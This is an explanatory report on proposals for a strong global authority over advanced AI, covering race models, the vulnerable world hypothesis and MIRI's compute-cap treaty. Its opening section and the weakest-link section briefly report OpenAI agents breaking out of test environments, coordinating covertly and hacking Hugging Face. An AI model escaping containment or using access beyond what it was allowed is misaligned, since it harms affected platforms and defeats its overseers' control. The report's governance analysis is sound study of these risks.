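# Centralised Global Governance of Advanced AI and Its Robustness Under Uncertainty

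## What a strong global authority over AI means

A global authority over artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international body with the means to make binding decisions on AI for states and companies and to enforce them. No such body exists. Since the 2010s, academics, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have proposed versions of it, ranging from an agency that inspects data centres to an international laboratory with the sole right to build the most powerful systems. The United Nations has so far set up a panel of experts and a forum for discussion.

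Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). They disagreed about what to do. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that people must keep control of AI. President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Even the campaigners did not call for a global body that week. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, called on every country to license AI companies under its own law.

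### The technology in question

Most proposals cover only the most capable AI systems, not ordinary software. Advanced autonomous AI is AI that can pursue long tasks with little human direction and could cause great harm if it escaped control. In an early case in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation describes the episode as part of the background to the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

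Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The word recently gained a second meaning when Trump announced in the same speech that AI as a whole would officially be called superintelligence. From here on, this report uses the narrower meaning because it is the one that matters for governance.

Developers produce a model by training it: a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, over and over, until its outputs fit the training data. Compute is the computing power this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total for training a language model at

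training compute ≈ 6 × (numbers in the model) × (pieces of text it learns from).

A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers that learns from 10 trillion word fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute cap is a legal limit on this total. Regulators like to target compute because it comes from large machines that somebody has to buy, house and power, and because few countries have many of them. The United States holds around three quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to UN figures cited in *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026).

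A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so a regulator who can order the company to stop can also stop the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Much of what an authority could do depends on there being a company it can give orders to.

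### From a panel of experts to a world government

Centralisation is the degree to which rule-making, oversight and enforcement sit in a single institution. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons for AI from the history of other international bodies. It stresses that centralisation is a spectrum. Trade is towards the centralised end, with most of its rules under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is towards the other, with hundreds of agreements that sometimes overlap.

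AI governance today is largely decentralised. Cihon and his co-authors found that the UN's labour, telecommunications and cultural agencies were all working on AI in 2020, as were the bodies that regulate shipping and aviation. The list has grown since. In July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States and China have a separate, narrow agreement on AI incidents.

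It helps to picture the possible institutions as a ladder, on which each step up gives an international body more to decide.

The **scientific panel** ranks lowest, since it assesses evidence and leaves decisions to governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and Dickinson calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory". Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel when the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

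A **standards body** goes further by writing technical rules that companies and governments may adopt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standards for subjects as varied as screw threads and information security, and has begun writing them for AI. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) saw early AI standard-setting by ISO and its sister body for electrical engineering, but little oversight or help with putting the standards into practice.

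An **inspectorate** checks whether states keep their promises. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to verify that governments are not diverting material to weapons. *International AI Institutions*, an Institute for Law & AI literature review covering 49 proposals for new bodies, finds that a significant part of the literature refers to some kind of "IAEA for AI".

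A **licensing agency with binding powers** decides in advance what anyone may build. The review describes a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for an International AI Safety Agency that would have to approve new training runs above a certain size and the release of AI systems. Developers would have to wait for the agency's approval, whereas inspection lets them proceed unless somebody finds a violation.

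A **single international project** removes the other developers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project with a monopoly, in law or in practice, on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work. The regulator and the developer would then be the same body or closely linked bodies.

The strongest form is a **world government**, which in the ordinary sense would rule on taxes, borders and war as well as on computers. Few writers on AI ask for this, but some propose something close to it. *International AI Institutions* quotes a proposal by Alexey Turchin and co-authors for a UN-backed control agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Such an agency would deal only with AI but have almost unlimited authority over it.

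The ladder is a simplification because two things increase together on it that can vary separately: how much an international body may order, and how much of the work a single body does. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a treaty, would leave low-risk AI to national governments and require licences under common safety standards for higher-risk systems. It would allow very high-risk systems only inside a joint international laboratory, and forbid anything that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards exist. The treaty would therefore use several steps of the ladder at once, each for a different class of system. It would also divide the work among a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, the laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes. Together these five organs would have a great deal of power, but that power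 would be only moderately centralised, at least if they can refuse one another in practice.

A body counts as a global authority, in the sense defined at the start, when its decisions are binding. The licensing agency and the single project clearly qualify. An inspectorate qualifies if states must admit it and somebody acts on its findings, and every stronger design includes one. The discussion below focuses on these three. World government is the outer limit, and is relevant mainly because an authority over AI might drift towards it. Panels and standards bodies matter mainly because they could supply knowledge to a stronger body, and would still be there if no stronger body were created.

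### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a more abstract term, "singleton", for extreme centralisation. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

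World government is only one way to meet this definition. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart could each be a singleton. Bostrom's least obvious example has no government, only a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accepted the code and could observe who complied, outsiders would do better by joining, and the code would spread until it was universal. If it were detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton, with the people and their shared code together as the "agency".

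The word "centralised" therefore does not specify the kind of rule. Two singletons can be equally centralised and differ in everything their inhabitants would care about, including whether those inhabitants choose the rulers. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid and inclined to micro-manage, as people expect of large bureaucracies. Some would, but others might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise leave people alone. Because the concept is so broad, we can infer that a singleton could solve global coordination problems, but very little about whether it would solve them well.

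Most of the institutions on the ladder are not singletons. A licensing agency with a few thousand staff and no army, for example, could not stop a major power from defying it. The single project is harder to classify. Bostrom thinks a singleton is a plausible outcome when one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, because it could use that lead to keep others from catching up. An international project with a monopoly on AGI would be well placed to gain such a lead, whatever its founders intended.

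### Four powers and what they depend on

Taken together, the strongest proposals would give a global authority four powers. The first is to limit what anyone may build, through caps, licences or bans, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The second is to inspect, so that parties to an agreement can check that the others comply, which diplomats call verification. The third is to punish. The proposed penalties collected in *International AI Institutions* range from trade barriers against uncertified countries to military force under a Security Council mandate. The fourth is to redistribute, by giving countries without an AI industry a share in the technology or in the wealth it creates.

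Hardly any proposal gives all four powers to one institution. Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies might perform, including setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, controlling inputs such as chips and data, and giving poorer countries access to advanced systems. They do not list penalties as a separate function, and access to a system is much less than a share of the profits. Yet the powers depend on each other. Limits have little effect unless someone can check compliance and punish violations, and countries that gain nothing from the arrangement have little reason to submit to it.

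Each power also rests on assumptions about the future. The central question is whether these powers still work if AI progress, the difficulty of alignment or world politics turns out differently than their designers assumed.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1 million in four years. An agency that plans to monitor the handful of companies able to spend $100 million would then have to monitor everyone able to spend $1 million. If the decline stalls, the original plan will work for much longer.

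Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If it proves easy, the authority will mostly have to deal with misuse. But if it proves very hard, a licensed laboratory that follows every rule may still lose control of what it builds, and the licence will have falsely reassured people. Nearly every design for the authority also assumes at least some cooperation between the United States and China. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

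Nobody can attach reliable odds to these possibilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. Waiting for better data does not remove the difficulty. According to Dickinson, the UN's scientific panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need reliable evidence before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have it.

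Under deep uncertainty, a governance arrangement should be judged on more than how well it does in the most likely future. A robust arrangement performs acceptably across many different futures. A fragile one, like the agency watching a handful of rich companies, performs well under certain assumptions but very badly when one of them fails. Resilience is the surrounding society's capacity to absorb harm, limit it and recover, so a more resilient society loses less when its regulator makes a mistake. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records when its computers fail is more resilient than one that cannot, whoever regulates AI.

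### Three ways to fail

"The authority fails" can mean at least three different things, and they call for different remedies.

An authority with a sound mandate may still fail to act against a harm because somebody blocks it or because it is too slow or too poorly informed. The IAEA is currently blocked in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let the agency's inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing it to do so in November 2026. The agency has trained staff and decades of experience, but it cannot gain access to the sites by itself.

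An authority with effective powers may also use them wrongly. A licensing agency might mistakenly approve a dangerous system because its tests measure the wrong thing, or forbid a harmless one that would have saved lives. Officials might also abuse their powers by using inspections to collect a rival country's trade secrets, or by refusing licences to protect companies based in the states that fund the agency. Outsiders can find it hard to tell error from abuse.

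Even a sound authority may not last, because its members may abandon it or somebody may overthrow it. Bostrom counts the League of Nations among the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government, yet Japan and Germany both walked out of it in 1933. An authority over AI could lose members in the same way. A powerful state could also stay in power over its own affairs and defy the authority, as Japan defied the League by keeping Manchuria. A company or an AI system might become strong enough to do the same, which is a danger the League did not face. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for averting human extinction from AI, treats the authority's survival as a design goal in its own right, and seeks international oversight that "does not collapse over time".

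Remedies for one weakness can worsen another. Inspectors with the right to enter by force would be harder to shut out, but more dangerous if the wrong people controlled them. A treaty that no country can leave prevents desertion, but it also removes members' simplest way to resist if the authority goes bad. In the extreme case the result is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change. Forethought recommends a monopoly on AGI and also recommends not locking in major decisions where possible, but it is not obvious that a project with such a monopoly could be relied on to avoid lock-in.

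## Why a single authority could succeed where separate governments fail

The case for a strong global authority rests on three arguments. First, competing developers may cut back on safety because their rivals do. Second, each independent project adds another chance of a disaster that would affect everyone. Third, some future invention may make mass destruction so easy or tempting that only much stronger government could prevent it. These arguments are worth separating because they depend on different facts and support different institutions.

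### The race to finish first

The race argument runs as follows:

1. A developer that spends less time and money on safety is more likely to finish first.
2. Finishing first is worth much more than finishing second.
3. A disaster harms everyone, including developers that were careful.
4. Each developer therefore gains by cutting safety, although all of them would be better off if nobody did.
5. Developers cannot make each other keep a promise of restraint, so an outside body must have the power to check and punish them.

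Suppose two developers, A and B, are building the same powerful system, and each can be careful or hasty. A system built carefully never causes a disaster, but one built hastily does so 20% of the time. If only one developer is hasty, it finishes first; otherwise each is equally likely to finish first. A developer gets 100 points for winning safely, 40 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. These illustrative numbers give the following average results, with A's points first.

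| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 70, 70 | 32, 80 |
| **A is hasty** | 80, 32 | 56, 56 |

A does better by being hasty, whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 80 by being hasty and 70 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 56 by being hasty and 32 by being careful. B reasons in the same way, so both are hasty and get 56, when they could each have had 70 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is an outside power that makes haste the worse choice for each side.

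The result depends on the numbers, however. If a hasty system causes a disaster 40% of the time, a developer that cheats on a careful rival gets only 60 points, so it does better to stay careful as long as it trusts the rival to do the same. In this example, that holds whenever the risk is above 30%. The developers then need reassurance more than punishment, and inspectors who can confirm that everyone is careful might be enough. Sharing the gains can have the same effect. If a rival's safe victory were worth 70 points instead of 40, mutual care would give each developer 85, more than the 80 from haste at the original risk.

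Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar pattern. Low risk sustains a perpetual race, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to slow down together. The assumption of hidden capabilities is realistic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the gap between the systems AI companies have released and those they use internally, and assumes that rivals observe the internal systems only after a delay.

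The third premise is also open to doubt. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, the risk from cutting corners falls only on the developer that cuts them. If AI disasters worked like that, reckless developers would harm only themselves, and there would be little need for a global authority.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race that researchers still build on. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

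Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also takes an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain, *se*/μ, equals the cost, 1/*n*. That gives *s* = μ/(*en*), so

probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(*en*)

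as long as μ is smaller than *en*, and zero otherwise. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams produce a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. If the enmity is only half as strong, two teams take no risk at all, and five take a risk of 60%.

Two further results complicate the design of an authority. First, the race is more dangerous when everyone knows every team's capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. An inspectorate that revealed who was ahead might therefore do harm unless it could also enforce safety, which nobody in the model can do. Second, having fewer teams does not always reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is at one half, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5. In this version only weak teams take risks,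 and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

Gan asks how much faster a race makes development. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps the whole advantage of being early. It will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the hazard, the accumulated risk of catastrophe, by at least

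*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is their monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is that prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = ½, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. For a common rule binding all three, the threshold is only *r*, or 0.25%, because no company loses its place when all of them slow down equally.

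In Gan's model, racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting assumption of 25%, the rule lowers the chance to about 4%. I put more weight on the direction of the effect than on the figures, and even the direction depends on researchers using the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. If safety knowledge does not grow, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and the common rule would not slow anyone down.

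Voluntary restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one company slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before.

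A race can be slowed without a global authority. In Gan's model, companies also slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them publish their capability findings at once, because nobody can then get ahead. He adds that in practice publication is delayed, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the findings too. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides gain by keeping it. Some rivalries may not need a pact. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

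People do seem to respond to the pressure these models describe. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If governments behave similarly, a country that is losing will be harder to keep in an agreement than one that is winning.

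### The weakest link

Even developers who are not racing can make mistakes, and more projects mean more opportunities for one. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Over ten years they add up to 100 project-years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A single project with the same 1% yearly risk has about a 10% chance of failing within ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If one failure is enough to harm everyone, an authority that reduces ten projects to one removes most of the danger.

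Careful projects cannot compensate for a careless one. If nine projects each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a tenth has a risk of 5%, the total risk over ten years is about 45%, compared with about 9% for the nine careful projects alone. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) points out that when many people can each take a step independently, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. This holds even if they all want the same thing and merely judge the evidence differently, which Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories each decide whether a system is safe to release, it will be released if the most optimistic one judges it safe, even if the other nine disagree.

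*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes probably had no realistic chance of causing a catastrophe, so it would be wrong to assign each one a 1% risk.

The calculation also assumes that the projects fail independently. But developers copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so a flaw in one system may be present in all of them. Suppose half of each project's yearly risk comes from a shared cause that would affect all ten at once. The ten-year risk is then about 42% instead of 63%, while a single project's risk stays at about 10%.

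Uncertainty about alignment can weaken the argument further. Suppose there is a 90% chance that aligning AI is easy and no project is dangerous, and a 10% chance that it is so hard that each project has a yearly risk of 10%. Each project still has an average risk of 1% in the first year, but over ten years the total risk is now about 10% with ten projects and 6.5% with one. Reducing the number of projects helps most when the risk per project is real but modest, because the number hardly matters if alignment is easy, and even a single project will probably fail if alignment is very hard.

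A single project may also be more dangerous than each of those it replaces. It would have all the talent and computing power, so it could move faster, and it would have no rival laboratory to notice its mistakes. If failures are independent, its yearly risk would have to reach 9.6%, nearly ten times that of each separate project, to match the combined risk of the ten. With the half-shared risk, that threshold falls to 5.4%. If the projects always fail together, the single project is worse as soon as its risk exceeds that of one separate project.

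Secret projects could undo the advantage. Suppose an authority closes nine of the ten projects, but two others continue in secret and are less careful, with a yearly risk of 3% each. The three remaining projects then have a ten-year risk of about 51%, not much lower than the original 63%. The argument therefore depends on the authority being able to find nearly all the dangerous developers, not just forbid their work.

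Finally, the argument assumes that a single failure would be catastrophic. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their testing environments in July 2026 did only limited damage. If most failures are like that, many projects will have many accidents that others can learn from, and the calculation above measures the wrong thing. It is unclear how far this example applies to much more capable systems.

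### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's argument is about technology in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. So far most balls have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to build one.

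Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains such a ball. More exactly, he hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives, with a few wanting to cause destruction. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world economic output for more than a decade.

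He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy for individuals (Type 1) | Nuclear bombs from household materials | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| Powerful actors gain by causing destruction (Type 2a) | A nuclear war that the side striking first survives | Global governance that can restrain states |
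| Very many people each gain by doing slight harm (Type 2b) | Global warming several times as severe as ours | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| A technology has a danger that nobody foresaw (Type 0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if less careful people do not follow |

Bostrom's larger argument includes a race to superintelligence, which he places in Type 2a. In such a race, the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

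He considers less drastic remedies before turning to surveillance and global governance. Halting all technological development would hardly be realistic, and in his view the permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Holding back selected technologies makes more sense, but it only buys time unless a protection is eventually found. Changing people's motives does little against Type 1. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, the world has about 8,000 such people, and halving their number would still leave 4,000.

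That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Policing alone would not be enough, because a global catastrophe could begin in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens. Global governance would be needed to compel that state to do so.

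Bostrom also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. A new vulnerability might give governments only days or hours to respond. He suggests that they could build surveillance capacity in advance without fully using it, and admits that this could make oppression more likely.

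The economist Robin Hanson objected that this approach is one-sided in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an earlier version of the paper. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson replied that if we look for new advantages of governance in extreme futures, we should look for new disadvantages too. He also said he had not seen data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive over time. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims such a trend, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because a single black ball could appear without a prior trend.

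People also disagree about whether surveillance follows from the hypothesis at all. In the comments on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster argued that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against an engineered pandemic. Good vaccines and protective equipment could stop it, while a government with total surveillance might have no interest in doing so. A reader replied that a Type 1 technology, by definition, devastates the world by default, so we must already be assuming that protective equipment will not save us. The poster answered that this makes the conclusion true by definition. I think both have a point. We can infer from the definition what a black ball would require, but not whether any real technology is one. To judge that, we would first have to ask how good the protection could be. Another commenter added that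 a protection still has to be deployed after it is invented, and it may have to work everywhere all the time, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's framework but thinks the urn metaphor is misleading because technologies depend on earlier ones. Researchers could therefore map where the dangerous technologies are likely to lie and act before anyone reaches them. He also warns that oppressive control may produce the people it is supposed to stop. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that protecting "humanity" could in practice mean a global security elite protecting its own interests and the existing hierarchy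 of states.

Hobson and Corry describe Bostrom as advocating extreme measures, while his defenders on the forum reply that he only analyses them. His text gives some support to both readings. He writes in the policy summary that a general ability to deal with inventions that democratise mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". But he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such a system would be desirable overall. He argues that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of stronger control roughly in proportion to its probability.

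### What kind of authority follows

The race argument supports the narrowest authority. It concerns only developers close enough to the front to win, so a treaty binding those companies and the states that host them could end the race without governing anyone else. But an incompetent authority could regulate the wrong thing and lose most of the benefit, even if everyone obeyed it. In Gan's model, making every company raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would also put more into the race. Adding a common limit on speed would cut it to about 4%.

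The weakest-link argument requires wider membership, because a dangerous project could be in any country with enough computers. It also requires an authority that can refuse projects even when they meet its standards, since approving every such project would not reduce their number. This argument comes closest to justifying a single international project. Even so, the authority would need power over only one industry, not over matters such as taxes or borders.

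The vulnerable world hypothesis can justify far-reaching measures, but Bostrom limits what follows from it. The world would need the capacity to prevent the very worst outcomes, such as wars between great powers and arms races in weapons of mass destruction, but not a body that makes states cooperate on everything else. The body would not necessarily have to be legitimate either. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would suffice for one superpower to become strong enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely.

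The argument that applies to AI may change as computing gets cheaper. If the price decline that Ho and colleagues cited continues for eight years, a system that costs $100 million to train today will cost $10,000. A narrow treaty could bind the few large organisations that can develop such a system now, but at the lower price almost anyone could develop one. If the system were dangerous enough, the world would then face a Type 1 vulnerability. The treaty would cover only a small fraction of the people able to cause a catastrophe, and extending it to the rest would mean monitoring ordinary computers and their owners.

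## Limits on AI development: setting, checking and enforcing them

A treaty on AI has to specify what it forbids, how breaches would be detected, and what would happen after one. One of the most detailed attempts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. The draft gives figures for most of its rules, so readers can calculate where the rules would work and where they would fail. Scher and colleagues present the figures as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

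### Who would decide

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate chip tracking, review training runs and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Each country would also run its own checks with its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

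Scher and colleagues chose this structure because they expect each country to insist on checking the other for itself, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same limits on training but would create a new International Superintelligence Agency. Its 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decide most matters by majority. If the United States and China fell out, the two-member council could no longer act, whereas the larger council could outvote either of them, assuming they had agreed to join on those terms.

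### What the agreement would forbid

The agreement sets three thresholds for training compute.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would give the technical body its code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during the run and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. The body could also make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

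The cap is low enough that some existing models exceed it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, and that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computation as the cap allows. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, as it made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

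A limit on what a system can do would be more direct than a limit on computation, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate computation before they start, and inspectors can check it from outside. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. It calls the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this is not enough to build it with the methods available when the agreement starts. It compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and who should therefore brake.

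The agreement would also restrict research, because a cap achieves little if researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. States would have to ban or supervise work on making general AI more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading training over many sites, and on better AI chips. Work on applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop progress.

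### An earlier ban and a licensing alternative

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP. His treaty is stricter in one respect, because it would forbid states from possessing or using systems above the cap as well as from building them. This would have ruled out OpenAI's GPT-4. But the treaty leaves most of the checking for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, promise to negotiate about an agency to verify the reports, and refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council.

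Miotti's draft also has no general restrictions on research. To account for dangerous AI needing less computation over time, it relies on a yearly conference in Geneva to adjust the cap. The MIRI agreement can be read as an attempt to fill in what Miotti's draft left open. Miotti has not softened his position, as the title of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) shows.

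*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would let development continue above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, including audits of developers' models and security. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Each approach depends on something nobody can yet confirm. Licensing depends on audits that can identify dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues reject it because they think regulators do not know how to align advanced AI any more than the companies do. A halt avoids that problem, but if alignment turns out to be easy, the world will have given up years of medical and economic benefits for little gain. A halt also needs a way to end. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest include a years-long record of success in alignment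 research and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, so the halt might eventually lead to something like the single international project.

### Finding the chips

Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes a machine needed to produce those processors. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

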